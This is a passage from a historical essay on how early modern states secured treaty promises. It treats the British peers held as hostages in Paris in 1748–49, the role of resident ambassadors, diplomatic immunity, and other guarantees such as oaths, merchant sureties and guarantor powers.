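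The newspapers printed the full treaty in November 1748. Politicians and the public were furious that only Britain had to give hostages, according to Eagles's short history of the affair, *'Persons of Rank and Distinction'*. On 12 November the *Westminster Journal* printed a letter from "A Briton", who thought the men who had agreed to the condition were the best ones to send. The writer denied that the negotiators had any right to promise the captivity of "the meanest Briton", let alone of two men of the first rank.

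A satirical etching followed on 8 December. Wellcome Collection's *The Earl of Sussex and Lord Cathcart stand within an embattled enclosure* describes it as showing the two hostages in a sort of prison while Sandwich stabs the British lion in front of them. One onlooker asks where the hostages are for Fort St George, the British fort at Madras, so the artist had noticed the same gap as the ministers.

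Some people also feared that sending two peers into foreign custody would infringe the privileges of Parliament, since peers normally sat in the House of Lords. The Duke of Richmond told his friend the Duke of Newcastle, the other secretary of state, that he did not think the government could lawfully agree to it. If it could, he added, a couple of Scottish peers might be found who "would not be sorry to go".

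The government did more or less that. Bedford and his colleagues proposed sending two peers who were not members of Parliament and held at least the rank of lieutenant-colonel. The first man chosen was George Yelverton, Earl of Sussex, who had not taken his seat in the Lords because, Eagles says, he was still under age. Newcastle called him "a very discreet, good kind of young man". Pelham wanted him to go with somebody older "whose name has been heard of", and suggested the Scottish Lord Home.

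The place went instead to Charles Cathcart, another Scottish peer, who served under the king's son, the Duke of Cumberland. Scottish peers elected only some of their number to the House of Lords, and they had not yet elected Cathcart. The National Archives' *Cumberland to Newcastle*, a catalogue summary of a letter of 3 November, records that he volunteered.

Henry IV had chosen his hostages by name at Vervins, but in 1748 France specified only a rank, so Britain could choose two peers it could easily spare. The two it sent, Sussex and Cathcart, held no great office and controlled nothing that France wanted. Eagles mentions no French objection to either of them. If France had wanted the hostages mainly as a hold over the British government, it would probably have been more particular about who they were. It seems to have cared more that Britain should be seen to send peers, as Hardwicke's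 remark about French pride also suggests.

### Nine months in Paris

The two men reached Paris that winter and appeared at court under the formal title of *otages*. They lived very well, and gave so many entertainments that getting more money from London was one of their chief concerns. Eagles thinks the high point for them was probably a private dinner with Louis XV in his alcove.

The government had given each hostage £1,000 in credit, which they said barely covered their carriages and first expenses. They also asked for silver plate for their table. Bedford replied on 15 December that the king would allow them another £1,000 each but no plate, because he was about to send an ambassador to Paris, whose household would be expensive enough. The king regarded them as "two persons of quality residing in France upon his service", with no official position. Bedford's letter never used the word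 "hostages", which the Brussels government had avoided in much the same way in 1598.

The two hostages' one serious annoyance was Charles Edward Stuart, who had led the rebellion of 1745 against George II and was living in Paris. He kept turning up in the same company as them, and they suspected he did it on purpose to humiliate them, as Eagles recounts.

Along with his letter, Bedford sent orders, signed by the king, for the return of the British conquests. There were three copies for Rear-Admiral Boscawen in the East Indies, two for Governor Hopson at Louisbourg and one addressed to all British governors in America. Sussex and Cathcart were to hand the orders to the French foreign minister, Puyzieulx, but only if he promised to send two copies of the matching French orders to London at once.

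This exchange was itself a form of security. Once France had George II's signed order to Governor Hopson, a French officer could carry it to Louisbourg and present it there, without relying on London to send one. Britain could still have broken its promise, but only by sending a second order cancelling the first. Puyzieulx had been careful about the details, asking for enough copies and raising a problem with how the orders for the East Indies were addressed. Bedford now addressed them to Boscawen "or, in his absence", to whoever was in command.

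At the end of August 1749 the French declared themselves satisfied that the British had left Cape Breton. Sussex and Cathcart were then free to go, but they accepted an invitation to stay on and returned to London at the end of October. Their absence did not harm their careers. Sussex took his seat in the Lords on 16 November, and the Scottish peers elected Cathcart to represent them there in 1752.

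Under Article IX, France could have kept the hostages longer. They were to stay until Britain had returned Cape Breton and everything it had taken in the East and West Indies, and the treaty set no final date. In Württemberg in the 1690s, France had used a dispute over the terms to hold its hostages for more than three years, but it did not do this in 1749.

### If Britain had refused

Article IX set no penalty for a breach. The hostages were to remain until Britain did what it had promised, so the direct consequence of a refusal would have been a longer stay. France could have made the stay less pleasant by confining the two men or keeping them from court. It would very probably not have killed them, since Valerius and Carl know of no such case in early modern Europe. In their letters between late September and December, the British ministers discussed the law, the expense and the humiliation,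 but never the hostages' safety.

France had stronger ways to respond. It could have kept Madras, or marched back into the Low Countries. Hardwicke pointed out that French troops could soon return there even after they had gone home. The guarantee therefore needs another term. Let L be what Britain would have lost through a breach in these other ways. With G as the gain from keeping Louisbourg, H as the value of the two hostages to Britain and q as the chance of losing them, Britain keeps its promise if

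G < L + q × H.

If L is already larger than G, the hostages make no difference. Suppose that Louisbourg was worth 100 to Britain, and that breaking the treaty would certainly have led to the indefinite detention of two minor peers, a loss of 10. The hostages would then have changed the outcome only if Britain's other losses came to between 90 and 100. Below 90, Britain would have broken the treaty despite the hostages, and above 100 it would have kept the treaty without them. This range is narrower when the hostages matter less to the side that gives them.

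In the autumn of 1748, Britain probably stood to lose much more by refusing to return Louisbourg (L) than it would gain (G). The ministers had given way on one point after another to get the peace signed, and Pelham wanted to start disbanding troops immediately. Refusing would have restarted a war that they believed the country could not afford. Britain's allies were already sending their armies home.

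By the following spring Britain had more reason to be tempted to keep Louisbourg. If France had already left the Low Countries, it would have had to conquer them again. Bedford had once hoped to use Cape Breton as a base for taking Canada, and keeping it would have pleased New England. Legg also argues that both sides suspected the peace was only a pause, and a government that expects another war soon has less reason to fear starting one. The first volume of Russell's edition ends on 31 December 1748, so its letters can't show whether any minister considered keeping Louisbourg in the months that followed. Still, Britain's finances had not recovered by the spring, and it would probably have returned the fortress even without the hostages.

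France gave no hostages for its own promises, so they allow a rough comparison. It handed Madras back in 1749 but did much worse in the West Indies. The two governments had agreed to evacuate St Lucia, St Vincent, Dominica and Tobago, and Legg describes British complaints about French delays there that went on until 1754. In 1750 Newcastle reported that a new governor of Martinique had refused to carry out the order because it was addressed to his predecessor. Puyzieulx had been careful to prevent much the same kind of problem in the British orders.

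France returned Madras without having given hostages, so the lack of hostages alone does not explain its delays on the islands. The obligation was clearer at Madras, which was a single town with a garrison, and everyone could see who held it. On the islands, the governments disagreed about what they had promised, since the French thought that evacuation meant removing soldiers and the British thought that the settlers had to leave as well. French hostages would not have settled that disagreement, and the disagreement would have given Britain a reason to keep them.

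## Did resident ambassadors make hostages unnecessary?

Resident ambassadors took over some of the work of keeping treaties going, but they did not make hostages unnecessary. A resident embassy is a permanent mission, whereas an envoy comes for one negotiation and then leaves. By the eighteenth century the main European courts all had resident embassies, which gave a ruler a regular way to find out whether a treaty partner was keeping its word, and to complain if it wasn't. In 1751, for example, a British diplomat living in Paris had to argue with the French about what "evacuation" meant in the West Indies. But an ambassador could not give a ruler something to lose by breaking a treaty, as a hostage did, and rulers went on asking for hostages for almost three centuries after the first residents appeared.

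### From Milan to the larger courts

A medieval ambassador usually travelled to a foreign ruler for a particular errand and went home afterwards. Garrett Mattingly's *Renaissance Diplomacy* (1955), still the classic account, places the shift to resident ambassadors in mid-fifteenth-century Italy. Milan, Venice, Florence, Naples and the papacy lay close together, changed allies often and could attack each other with little warning. Francesco Sforza, who made himself duke of Milan in 1450, kept one man, Nicodemo da Pontremoli, at Florence for most of two decades. After the peace of Lodi in 1454, the Italian powers formed a league. Its members had to watch their allies about as closely as their enemies, and resident ambassadors soon became normal among them.

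The larger monarchies were slower to adopt resident ambassadors. Milan had a resident with Louis XI of France in the 1460s, and Ferdinand of Aragon, who wanted allies against France, kept one in London from 1495. The wars that began with the French invasion of Italy in 1494 gave other rulers a reason to do the same, and Francis I built up a French network after 1515. Religious hostility later closed some of these embassies, and England and Spain had no residents at each other's courts for about twenty years after 1584.

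Mattingly also thought the purpose of the job had changed. Bernard du Rosier, a French churchman, wrote in a 1436 treatise on ambassadors that their business was peace. Around 1490 the Venetian Ermolao Barbaro told them to do whatever would best preserve and enlarge their own state. An ambassador who followed Barbaro's advice might support a treaty or help his state break it.

More recent historians doubt that the resident ambassador was invented at a particular place and time. In *Communication and Conflict* (2015), Isabella Lazzarini describes Italian governments that dealt with each other through merchants, secretaries and clerics as well as titled ambassadors, and she thinks long postings grew out of this habit of constant negotiation. If she is right, rulers knew a good deal about each other before anyone held the title of resident, and resident embassies changed less than one might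 conclude from a list of appointments.

Resident ambassadors also spent much of their time on matters other than treaties. Matuschek (2010), in *Habsburg*, cites an edition of 99 letters between Maximilian II, the Austrian Habsburg ruler, and his ambassador in Madrid. The letters run from November 1563 to December 1565, nearly one a week. Of the 99, 45 mention at least one of sixteen plans for royal marriages.

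### What a resident did for a treaty

An ambassador's first use was to report on preparations for a breach. When the Earl of Albemarle went to Paris in 1749, he had private instructions, which Legg prints, to find out the state of the French finances and whether unrest might upset the plans for reforming them. He was also to learn how long France would need to rebuild its navy, how many soldiers it really had, and how it might increase them or "put them in motion". He was to find out about secret negotiations with Prussia, Sweden and the Ottomans, and which of two ministers, Puyzieulx or d'Argenson, had more influence with the king. Breaking an important treaty usually takes money, troops and a minister who favours it, so good reports on these could give London months of warning.

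A resident could also work on clauses that the two sides read differently. Joseph Yorke, the embassy secretary who reached Paris before Albemarle, had to deal with Tobago, which both countries claimed. In March 1749 Puyzieulx answered the British claim by citing the Treaty of Nijmegen, a peace of the 1670s, according to the National Archives' *Folio 114*, a catalogue summary of one of Yorke's letters. In May the secretary of state, Bedford, sent Yorke two letters on the same day. One repeated the British claim and insisted that France evacuate Tobago at once, as its ministers had promised. The other, entirely in cipher, told him to find out whether France might agree to leave Tobago and three other islands neutral. Bedford had some hope of this because Puyzieulx had admitted to Yorke that a settlement on Tobago mattered little to French trade. A resident who saw the minister every week could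 press a demand and also explore a possible retreat from it, which a government could hardly do in a single public letter.

Small concessions sometimes followed. That autumn France lifted a charge on shipping, the *droit de fret*. The National Archives' *Folio 251* records that Bedford, in return, sent Albemarle a copy of a letter that reprimanded Grenville, the governor of Barbados, for his conduct over Tobago and ordered the island evacuated until commissioners had settled who owned it. Albemarle could show this letter to the French, though it did not end the wider quarrel over the islands.

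A case from Nova Scotia shows how an ambassador could handle a complaint. According to dispatches from its British governor, a French officer occupied disputed land there in the spring of 1750 on the orders of La Jonquière, the governor of Canada. The officer also burned the town of Beaubassin and took its inhabitants across the river, although he admitted that the town was British. On 7 July, Albemarle, the British ambassador in Paris, gave a written complaint to Puyzieulx, the French foreign minister. Puyzieulx disowned La Jonquière, treated him as a madman, and accepted that France owed satisfaction if the facts proved true.

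The French navy minister then wrote to La Jonquière, and Albemarle obtained the text, which contained nothing about restitution or satisfaction. Albemarle refused to accept the formal French reply. The Duke of Newcastle told him to confront Puyzieulx with the difference between Puyzieulx's promise and the order, and to ask for new orders, with duplicates for himself. Without an ambassador, London might have known only about the promise. Albemarle discovered within a month that France was not keeping it, but he had no means of enforcing it.

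Albemarle could at least avoid making matters worse. A British commodore in the West Indies had told a French governor that he would treat the French settlers as bandits. Albemarle left that phrase out when he discussed the affair with Puyzieulx.

Finally, a resident could warn the other side of the consequences of a breach. In 1773 France was preparing a fleet to protect the new royal government in Sweden from Russia. Lord Stormont, the British ambassador in Paris, told the French that they could help Sweden with money or soldiers, but that if they sent a fleet to the Baltic, Britain would send one too. The French moved the squadron to Toulon instead, and after more protests from Stormont they gave up the expedition. Legg counts this as something like a diplomatic victory, though he attributes the move to Toulon to Louis XV's fit of temper.

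### The person nobody may hold

Unlike a hostage, who secures a promise because the other side can hold him, an ambassador is useful largely because the other side is not allowed to detain him. An ambassador who could be imprisoned for sending home bad news would hesitate to send it, and his government would have to wonder whether he wrote his favorable reports under threat. The law of nations, the rules that early modern jurists considered binding on sovereigns in their dealings with each other, therefore protected ambassadors. In 1625, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius treated an ambassador as if he were outside the territory where he lived.

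This protection had to cover people whom their hosts had good reason to dislike. In 1584 the Spanish ambassador in London, Bernardino de Mendoza, was deeply involved in a plot against Elizabeth I. Her government consulted the jurist Alberico Gentili and then expelled Mendoza without a trial. In *The British Embassy in Paris, 1714-63*, Anderson describes how the Earl of Stair, the British ambassador in 1715, hired agents on the roads out of Paris to stop James Stuart, the exiled claimant to the British throne, by any means they could.

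Britain wrote the rule into statute after failing to respect it. In July 1708 bailiffs pulled the Russian ambassador, Andrei Matveev, out of his coach in London and arrested him for a debt that William Blackstone put at fifty pounds in his *Commentaries* (1765). Peter the Great demanded that the offenders be executed, but English law provided no such punishment. Parliament instead passed the Act of 1708, which voided any legal process to arrest an ambassador or his servants, or to seize his goods. Anyone who began such a process was deemed to have violated the law of nations, and the senior judges could punish him as they saw fit. Queen Anne sent the tsar a decorated copy of the Act with her apologies.

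Immunity let an ambassador speak freely for his government, but it also made him useless as security for its promises. Schelling gives the example of a company that gains from being open to lawsuits. An ambassador was in the opposite position, because once the courts could not touch him, his tradesmen had less reason to give him credit.

Governments had a practical reason to respect immunity, since most of them had ambassadors abroad. In 1717 Britain arrested the Swedish ambassador, Carl Gyllenborg, for conspiring with the Stuarts. Sweden promptly arrested the British envoy in Stockholm, and the two governments later exchanged them. Each man had in effect been a hostage for the other's safety, but neither guaranteed that his government would hand over a fortress or repay a debt.

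### Ambassadors in the Seven Towers

The Ottoman Empire followed a different practice. Steiger (1999), in *Rechtliche Strukturen der Europäischen Staatenordnung 1648-1792*, counts the sultan as part of the European order after 1648, although treaties with him sometimes differed in structure from those among Christian powers. Several European rulers kept permanent representatives in Constantinople. The sultan protected them during peace but might imprison them in the Yedikule, the fortress of the Seven Towers, when war began. Sultans imprisoned a Russian ambassador there at the start of wars in 1710, 1768 and 1787.

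In one case, an ambassador and treaty hostages ended up in the same prison. An Ottoman army surrounded Peter the Great at the river Prut in July 1711. To get out, he promised to return the fortress of Azov and stop interfering in Poland, and he left two hostages, his vice-chancellor Pyotr Shafirov and the son of Field Marshal Sheremetev. Peter was slow to give up Azov and kept troops in Poland. Late in 1712 the sultan declared war again and imprisoned the hostages in the Seven Towers with the Russian ambassador, Pyotr Tolstoy. By then Shafirov's role was hard to distinguish from an ambassador's, because he had been negotiating for Russia since he arrived. He continued to negotiate, and in 1713 he helped make the peace that led to the prisoners' release.

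An imprisoned ambassador was a poor guarantee. The sultan usually imprisoned the ambassador when declaring war, and by then any threat to do so had already failed. Holding him could also delay peace. Catherine the Great refused to negotiate over the war of 1768 until the Ottomans freed her ambassador, Aleksei Obreskov, who had spent more than two years in captivity. Imprisoning an ambassador also deprived the sultan of the most convenient person to bargain with.

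The Ottomans risked less by this practice than France or Britain would have, because until 1793 they kept no permanent ambassadors in Europe against whom others could retaliate. This suggests that fear of retaliation, as well as legal principle, protected ambassadors elsewhere. Western rulers had sometimes violated ambassadors' immunity too. In 1528 Charles V and Francis I went to war and detained each other's ambassadors, while Francis's two sons were still hostages in Spain.

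### Three centuries of overlap

Rulers used hostages and resident ambassadors together, so the ambassadors did not simply replace the hostages. In 1550 England agreed to sell Boulogne back to France. *Edward VI*, a calendar of state papers published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office, lists the commission given to three Englishmen that April to deliver and receive the hostages. A special French embassy came to England in May, and Sir John Mason went to France as the English resident that same spring.

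The French noblemen who went to England in 1559 as security for Calais are a better test, because they stayed for years. During that time a succession of French ambassadors served in London, and England had ambassadors in France. Neither government treated the ambassadors as a reason to send the noblemen home. In 1563, while the two countries were fighting over Le Havre, the French even locked up Sir Nicholas Throckmorton, whom Elizabeth had sent to negotiate.

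The replacement theory may still account for some of the overlap between hostages and resident ambassadors. Governments usually closed their embassies when war broke out, so the two sides often had no residents at each other's courts when they signed a peace treaty. A hostage could fill the gap until the embassies reopened. This fits the six weeks that the hostages of Vervins spent in France, but it can't explain why England kept French noblemen for five years while France had a working embassy there.

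Embassies became more common over the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries while hostages became rarer, which is consistent with embassies having made hostages unnecessary. But both trends may have had another cause, such as the growing number of matters on which the same governments had to deal with each other every year. No one has counted hostage clauses and embassies court by court, which could help distinguish between the two explanations.

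### Paris in 1748 and 1749

Britain and France had closed their embassies in 1744, so neither had a resident ambassador at the other's court when they agreed on the hostages in October 1748. The embassies reopened while the hostages were in Paris. The table gives dates in the continental calendar.

| Date | The two hostages | British diplomats in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| October 1748 | Britain agrees to send them | None |
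| Winter 1748 | They arrive | None |
| 27 January 1749 | In Paris | Yorke receives his instructions in London |
| 15 March 1749 | In Paris | Yorke is at work |
| 23 August 1749 | In Paris | Albemarle is at work, with Yorke as secretary |
| 28 August 1749 | Bedford tells Albemarle to ask for their release | Albemarle and Yorke |
| End of October 1749 | They reach London | Albemarle and Yorke |

Eagles recounts that the two peers had no embassy to announce them, so they had to present themselves to the French authorities and explain who they were. For a few weeks they then did some of an embassy's work themselves, exchanging orders with Puyzieulx, which an ambassador would normally have done.

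Yorke took over the diplomacy. The day after his formal instructions, Bedford wrote to him about French encroachments in North America. The National Archives' *Folio 94* shows that by mid-March he was talking to Puyzieulx about northern Europe and Charles Edward Stuart. Stuart had been a nuisance to the hostages, and Puyzieulx did not want to remove him by force from the papal territory of Avignon.

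France also had someone in London. The House of Lords' list of diplomatic letters, *Papers Dealing with French Encroachment in America*, includes a memorial on Nova Scotia by a Mr Durand, dated 7 June 1749, which Bedford forwarded to Yorke with the British answer. Durand was probably handling French business until the new ambassador, Mirepoix, took over later that year.

The absence of embassies may have made France a little more anxious for security in October 1748, but it cannot have been the main reason for the hostages. Both governments expected to exchange ambassadors soon, and a French resident in London could not have seen whether British troops were leaving Cape Breton. France also kept the hostages after Yorke and then Albemarle arrived. Article IX entitled it to, but nobody seems to have suggested that an ambassador could replace them.

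Britain still had both hostages and an ambassador in France at the end of the affair. The National Archives' *Folio 166* summarises the letter of 28 August, in which Bedford told Albemarle that confirmation of the evacuation of Louisbourg was coming and that he should ask France to release Sussex and Cathcart from their parole. Bedford also told him to protest about the conduct of the governor of Canada in Nova Scotia. The hostages were about to go home because Britain had kept a promise that anyone on the spot could check, while the ambassador was staying to deal with a dispute over a frontier that nobody had drawn.

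### Seeing a breach and punishing it

That division of labour can be put into the inequality. As before, G is the gain from a breach, L the loss through war or reprisals, and q × H the expected loss from the hostage. But the other side can respond only if it finds out in time. If d is the chance that it does, the promise holds when

G < d × (L + q × H).

An embassy raises d, the chance that a breach is discovered. Suppose a state would gain 100 (G) by breaking a treaty without hostages, and would lose 150 (L) if discovered. If the chance of discovery is one half, the expected loss is 75, so the state is better off breaking the treaty. A good ambassador who raises the chance to 0.8 raises the expected loss to 120, so the state is better off keeping its promise. But if L is only 80, the state still gains by breaking the treaty even when discovery is certain.

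A hostage might then make the difference. Suppose he adds an expected loss of 45, for a total of 125. With a 0.9 chance of discovery, the breaker expects to lose 112.5 and keeps the promise. Without the hostage, the expected loss under the same embassy would be 72. With the hostage but only an even chance of discovery, it would be 62.5. Both are less than 100. In such a case the hostage is still necessary, and the ambassador makes him more effective.

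Most early modern hostages, however, secured the return of a town or the payment of a sum, where d, the chance of detecting a breach, was already close to 1. Henry IV, for example, did not need an ambassador to find out whether the Spanish were in Calais. Embassies helped most with promises that were vague or hard to observe, which hostages had always secured badly. Embassies and hostages therefore served the same purpose less often than we would expect if one had replaced the other.

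Ambassadors were not always good at detection either. Stormont watched the French ports closely in 1776 and 1777, while France was quietly helping the American rebels. He reported that the foreign minister, Vergennes, "avoids direct falsehood, but does not avoid evasion". But he could not tell from the ships he counted what France would do with them, and in the summer of 1777 he still thought it so cautious that the Americans would surrender before it decided to intervene. France openly took the Americans' side the next year.

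An ambassador could not supply L either. When Stormont warned France off the Baltic in 1773, the threat behind the warning was a British fleet. A few years earlier, Britain's diplomats had protested repeatedly as France took over Corsica, but their government was not prepared to fight. By the end of 1769 France had the island, and the British government could only remark that its suspicions had been correct.

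A government that wanted to delay could use embassies to do so. By late November 1751, the House of Lords list of letters about French encroachments in America had reached 126 entries, and commissioners had been meeting in Paris for more than a year. In 1753 Newcastle complained that the French were deliberately "keeping all disputes on foot" while professing their love of peace. Albemarle died suddenly in December 1754, when the two countries were close to war over the Ohio valley, and the British government did not send another ambassador.

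## Which other guarantees did treaties use instead?

An ambassador could report a breach but could not punish it. Early modern rulers had several other securities for that, and often put more than one into the same treaty. Each depended on someone who would lose if the treaty was broken and someone who would ensure that loss.

| Security | Who would lose by a breach | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
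| Oath | The ruler who had sworn | The Church |
| Ratification by subjects | The ruler | His own nobles and towns |
| Merchants as sureties | Merchants with property in the other ruler's lands | The other ruler |
| Legal duty | The state that broke the treaty | The injured state |
| Guarantor power | The state that broke the treaty | A third state, at its own expense |
| Territorial pledge | The state that had handed over the land | Nobody, since the creditor already held it |

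### The oath and the Church

*Pacta Sunt Servanda or International Guarantee* (1925) lists the means by which states confirmed treaties up to about 1600, beginning with the oath. Rulers, their negotiators and other important people swore oaths. Lesaffer (2004), in *Peace Treaties and International Law in European History*, analysed more than a hundred peace treaties from about 1450 to 1648 and found that the parties confirmed almost all of them by oath. After the peace of Arras in 1482, the king of France and his heir had to swear on the consecrated host, the True Cross, the canon of the Mass or the Gospels.

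Breaking a treaty oath was perjury, which was a sin, so canon law applied to any treaty that a ruler had sworn to keep. A church court could excommunicate him or place his lands under an interdict, which also punished his subjects by suspending most religious services. Until about 1540, the parties commonly submitted explicitly to the pope and his courts. Lesaffer notes that this was largely redundant, since the oath already brought them under church jurisdiction, but that the papal courts were, at least in theory, the most neutral available.

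But a pope who could punish a perjurer could also release a ruler from his oath. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel collected examples in *The Law of Nations* (1758). In 1444 a papal legate absolved Władysław, king of Poland and Hungary, from a treaty he had just made with the Ottoman sultan. Władysław attacked, and died with much of his army at Varna. In 1556 another legate absolved Henry II of France from his oath to keep the truce of Vaucelles. Vattel was a Protestant who chose these cases to discredit the papacy, but they do show that the popes who enforced oaths had their own aims. Popes wanted war against the Turks, and sometimes against the Habsburgs, so an oath was weak security for a peace that the pope disliked.

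Rulers tried to guard against popes releasing treaty parties from their oaths. Under a treaty of 1371 between France and Scotland, the pope was to absolve the Scots from their sworn truce with England, then promise never to absolve either country from the oaths they were about to take to each other. Some later treaties required the parties to renounce in advance all dispensations from their oaths.

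The Reformation did more damage to the treaty oath. A Protestant prince did not recognise the pope's authority, so excommunication could not deter him from breaking his oath. Lesaffer finds that references to church jurisdiction disappeared from treaties after 1540, first from those involving Protestants and then from those between Catholics. The peace of Vervins had none, though both kings were Catholic. Princes kept swearing to treaties until the end of the seventeenth century, but by then the oath was mostly an addition to the signed and sealed ratification.

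Historians disagree about how much security rulers lost. Steiger argues that the written ratification made the 1544 peace of Crépy between Francis I and Charles V binding, and that the oath only added a personal obligation. Lesaffer accepts this for 1544 and later, but thinks that in the first decades of the sixteenth century nobody would have considered an important treaty secure without the sanction of canon law. Rulers asked for fewer hostages even though, if Lesaffer is right, they lost a major security within a generation and might have been expected to ask for more hostages to make up for it.

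### Subjects and merchants

A prince could also have his own subjects guarantee a treaty. In many treaties from the fourteenth to the early sixteenth century, the prince promised that leading nobles, bishops and towns would ratify the agreement alongside him, which committed them to support the other side if he broke it. Philip of Cleves swore a similar oath to the Flemish in 1488 and kept it by fighting Maximilian for four years.

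Rulers probably disliked having their subjects swear to resist them if they broke a treaty. By the second half of the sixteenth century the practice had almost disappeared outside the Holy Roman Empire, which Lesaffer takes as a sign that kings were gaining sole control of foreign affairs. A promise to register the treaty with the higher courts survived, mainly in France and Spain.

Treaties could also use merchants as guarantors. The law of reprisal already allowed a creditor to seize the goods of any of a prince's subjects for another subject's unpaid debts. A treaty could narrow this risk by naming particular merchants who lived or held property in the other ruler's lands and fixing the sum they would be liable for. Princes used this method mostly to secure dowries, as in the Treaty of Madrid, but one of the treaties of Cateau-Cambrésis used it to secure the whole agreement.

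Like hostages, these merchants stood to lose if someone else broke a promise, and the other ruler could act against them without outside help. He would also find it easier to seize a warehouse than to harm a nobleman, but the king who had made the promise might not care much about a merchant's warehouse. Lesaffer finds that merchant sureties and hostages both became less common in the seventeenth century, so the merchants can hardly have replaced the hostages.

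Princes often pledged all their goods and possessions as well. According to Lesaffer, this guarantee was worthless in practice, except that it gave the injured side a just cause for war to recover its damages.

### A duty without a court

Once Europe had no common church, lawyers needed a reason for keeping treaties that Catholics and Protestants could both accept. The division hindered even the making of peace. Steiger mentions that Fabio Chigi, the papal mediator at Münster in the 1640s, refused even to speak to the Protestant powers.

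Grotius based the duty to keep treaties on natural law, a set of rules that people can discover by reasoning about human nature. He wrote that these rules would hold even if there were no God. One of them is that people must keep their agreements, and it binds a ruler whatever his own religion or his treaty partner's. Steiger thinks Grotius was probably the first writer to treat the law of treaties at any length. *On the Public Faith, by Which War is Concluded*, a chapter of his 1625 book, covers peace treaties, hostages, pledges, and how far a king's peace binds his state and his successors.

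In the fifteenth century a treaty was legally a contract between two princes as individuals, so when one of them died, it was open to dispute whether his heir had to keep it. England and France agreed in 1492 that their peace of Étaples would last until a year after both kings had died. The rule that a treaty automatically binds successors gained acceptance only around 1600. In 1758 Vattel wrote that a king who makes a public treaty binds the whole nation, though he accepted that some treaties might end when the king died.

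Neither Grotius nor Vattel could supply a court to judge treaty disputes. In the system Vattel described, each nation judges for itself what it owes, and an injured nation may enforce its rights by war. He called a treaty-breaker an enemy of all nations, against whom others may form a league, but only if the sovereign's excuses are plainly frivolous or he offers none. Otherwise, other sovereigns have no right to judge him, because he may have good reasons for thinking himself released. Very few treaty-breakers would have met Vattel's conditions for a league. Maximilian and Francis I both pleaded duress, and when France kept Calais it could cite the English troops in Le Havre.

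A state that broke a treaty lost only what the injured state could take from it, just as it would have without any law. Legal Anthology's *The Law of Nations*, a commentary on Vattel, objects that the duties Vattel describes have force because he assumes that states serve their own interest by fulfilling them. If we doubt that assumption, the law seems merely to excuse whatever states choose to do.

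The law still helped in smaller ways. A new king could no longer say that his father's promise had died with his father. Agreed rules of interpretation made some excuses harder to use, and the injured side could retaliate without looking like the aggressor, which might persuade a neighbour to help or at least to stay out. Suppose a state would gain 100 by breaking a treaty and lose 95 through war and reprisals. If it would also lose 10 in support because its legal case is bad, it is better off keeping the treaty. If it would lose only 40 through war and reprisals, it would still gain from a breach even after losing the extra 10. Legal duty therefore makes the most difference when a state already has nearly enough reason to keep its word.

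### Westphalia and its guarantors

A guarantor power is a third state that promises to act against whichever party breaks a treaty. Vattel distinguished it from a surety, who must fulfil the promise himself if the promiser fails to. A guarantor only has to do its best to make the promiser perform, so Vattel advised anyone owed money to ask for a surety.

The most famous guarantee was part of the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in October 1648. The emperor made one treaty with France, at Münster, and another with Sweden, at Osnabrück, and both also covered the princes and cities of the Empire. The preamble of the *Treaty of Westphalia* credits the Venetian ambassador, Alvise Contarini, with about five years of impartial mediation. A guarantor's obligation began when the parties signed, which was when a mediator's work ended.

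The guarantee clause obliged all the parties to defend every article of the peace against anyone, regardless of religion. The injured party first had to submit the dispute to a friendly settlement or the ordinary courts, and urge the offender not to use force. If three years passed without a solution, all the parties had to join the injured side and help it with advice and arms.

The pope declared several articles of the peace void, even though the parties had sworn to uphold them. The parties went ahead without him, having in effect taken over enforcement from the Church.

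The arrangement had weaknesses. Three years is a long time to wait for help against an army, and the guarantors had to agree on who had broken the peace. The guarantors also had ambitions of their own, and the clause gave France and Sweden, as parties to the peace, a legal ground for intervening in Germany whenever they wished. In 1757 both cited it when they joined the war against Frederick II of Prussia, who had invaded Saxony the year before. The invasion was a real breach of the peace of the Empire, but Sweden also hoped to recover land in Pomerania that it had lost to Prussia. Vattel warned that a powerful sovereign might use a guarantee to become the arbiter of its neighbours' affairs, so he held that a guarantor may not interfere unless one of the parties asks it to.

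The peace succeeded in one respect, since Germany had no more religious wars on the scale of the Thirty Years' War. The guarantee may have contributed, but so may the Empire's own courts and assembly, which settled many disputes before anyone considered calling in France or Sweden.

### The Pragmatic Sanction

A few decades later, the emperor Charles VI put far more trust in guarantees. He had no surviving son, and his Pragmatic Sanction of 1713 provided that his lands would pass undivided to a daughter if he left no male heir. He spent much of his reign persuading other rulers to guarantee it, and he made concessions in return. Britain agreed in 1731 after Charles promised to close the Ostend Company, his subjects' successful trading venture in Asia. France agreed as part of a settlement that eventually gave it Lorraine. Prussia had agreed in the 1720s.

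Charles died on 20 October 1740, and his daughter Maria Theresa succeeded him. On 16 December Frederick II marched into Silesia, one of her richest provinces. The next year France sent an army to support the elector of Bavaria, who claimed a large part of the inheritance.

France's excuse was that a guarantee cannot override the rights of a third party, so if Bavaria's claim was good, France had never been bound to oppose it. Vattel thought the general principle sound but left open whether it fitted the facts. A guarantor that wants to escape its obligation can usually find a similar argument, because it has to examine the merits of the dispute before it acts and nobody else can overrule its conclusion.

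The guarantees did not fail completely. Britain gave Maria Theresa money and later sent troops, and the Dutch helped too. Both had their own strong reasons to keep France from dominating the continent. She kept most of her inheritance but lost Silesia.

Charles gave up the Ostend Company at once, but the guarantors would have to keep their promises only after his death, when he could no longer offer them anything or punish them. He took no security for those promises. A guarantee is itself only a promise, so if the guarantor has no interest in keeping it, the creditor needs another guarantee behind it.

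### Five guarantees in 1748

The peace of Aix-la-Chapelle ended the war that Frederick had begun, and the negotiators responded to the failure of the old guarantees by writing new ones. Five consecutive articles of the *Treaty of Aix la Chapelle* contain them:

| Article | What the powers guaranteed |
|---|---|
| XIX | The succession of George II's family in Britain |
| XX | George II's possessions in Germany |
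| XXI | The Pragmatic Sanction, except for the lands that Maria Theresa or her father had given up |
| XXII | Silesia and the county of Glatz, to the king of Prussia |
| XXIII | The execution of the whole treaty |

Article XXI renewed the promise that Frederick had broken when he took Silesia, and Article XXII guaranteed Silesia to him. Maria Theresa was one of the guarantors, but she did not accept the loss for long. She allied with France in 1756, and in 1757 France, which had also guaranteed Silesia to Frederick, agreed to help her recover it. He still had the province when the war ended in 1763, but he owed this to his army, British money and Russia's withdrawal.

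Under the general guarantee in Article XXIII, six other powers formally backed Britain's promise to return Cape Breton to France. France still insisted on two British peers as hostages. Austria and the Dutch Republic had just fought on Britain's side and were very unlikely to go to war to recover a fortress for France. Demanding hostages humiliated Britain and caused an argument, which France could have avoided if it had trusted the guarantee. The demand is good evidence that in 1748 a guarantee by other powers was still no substitute for hostages.

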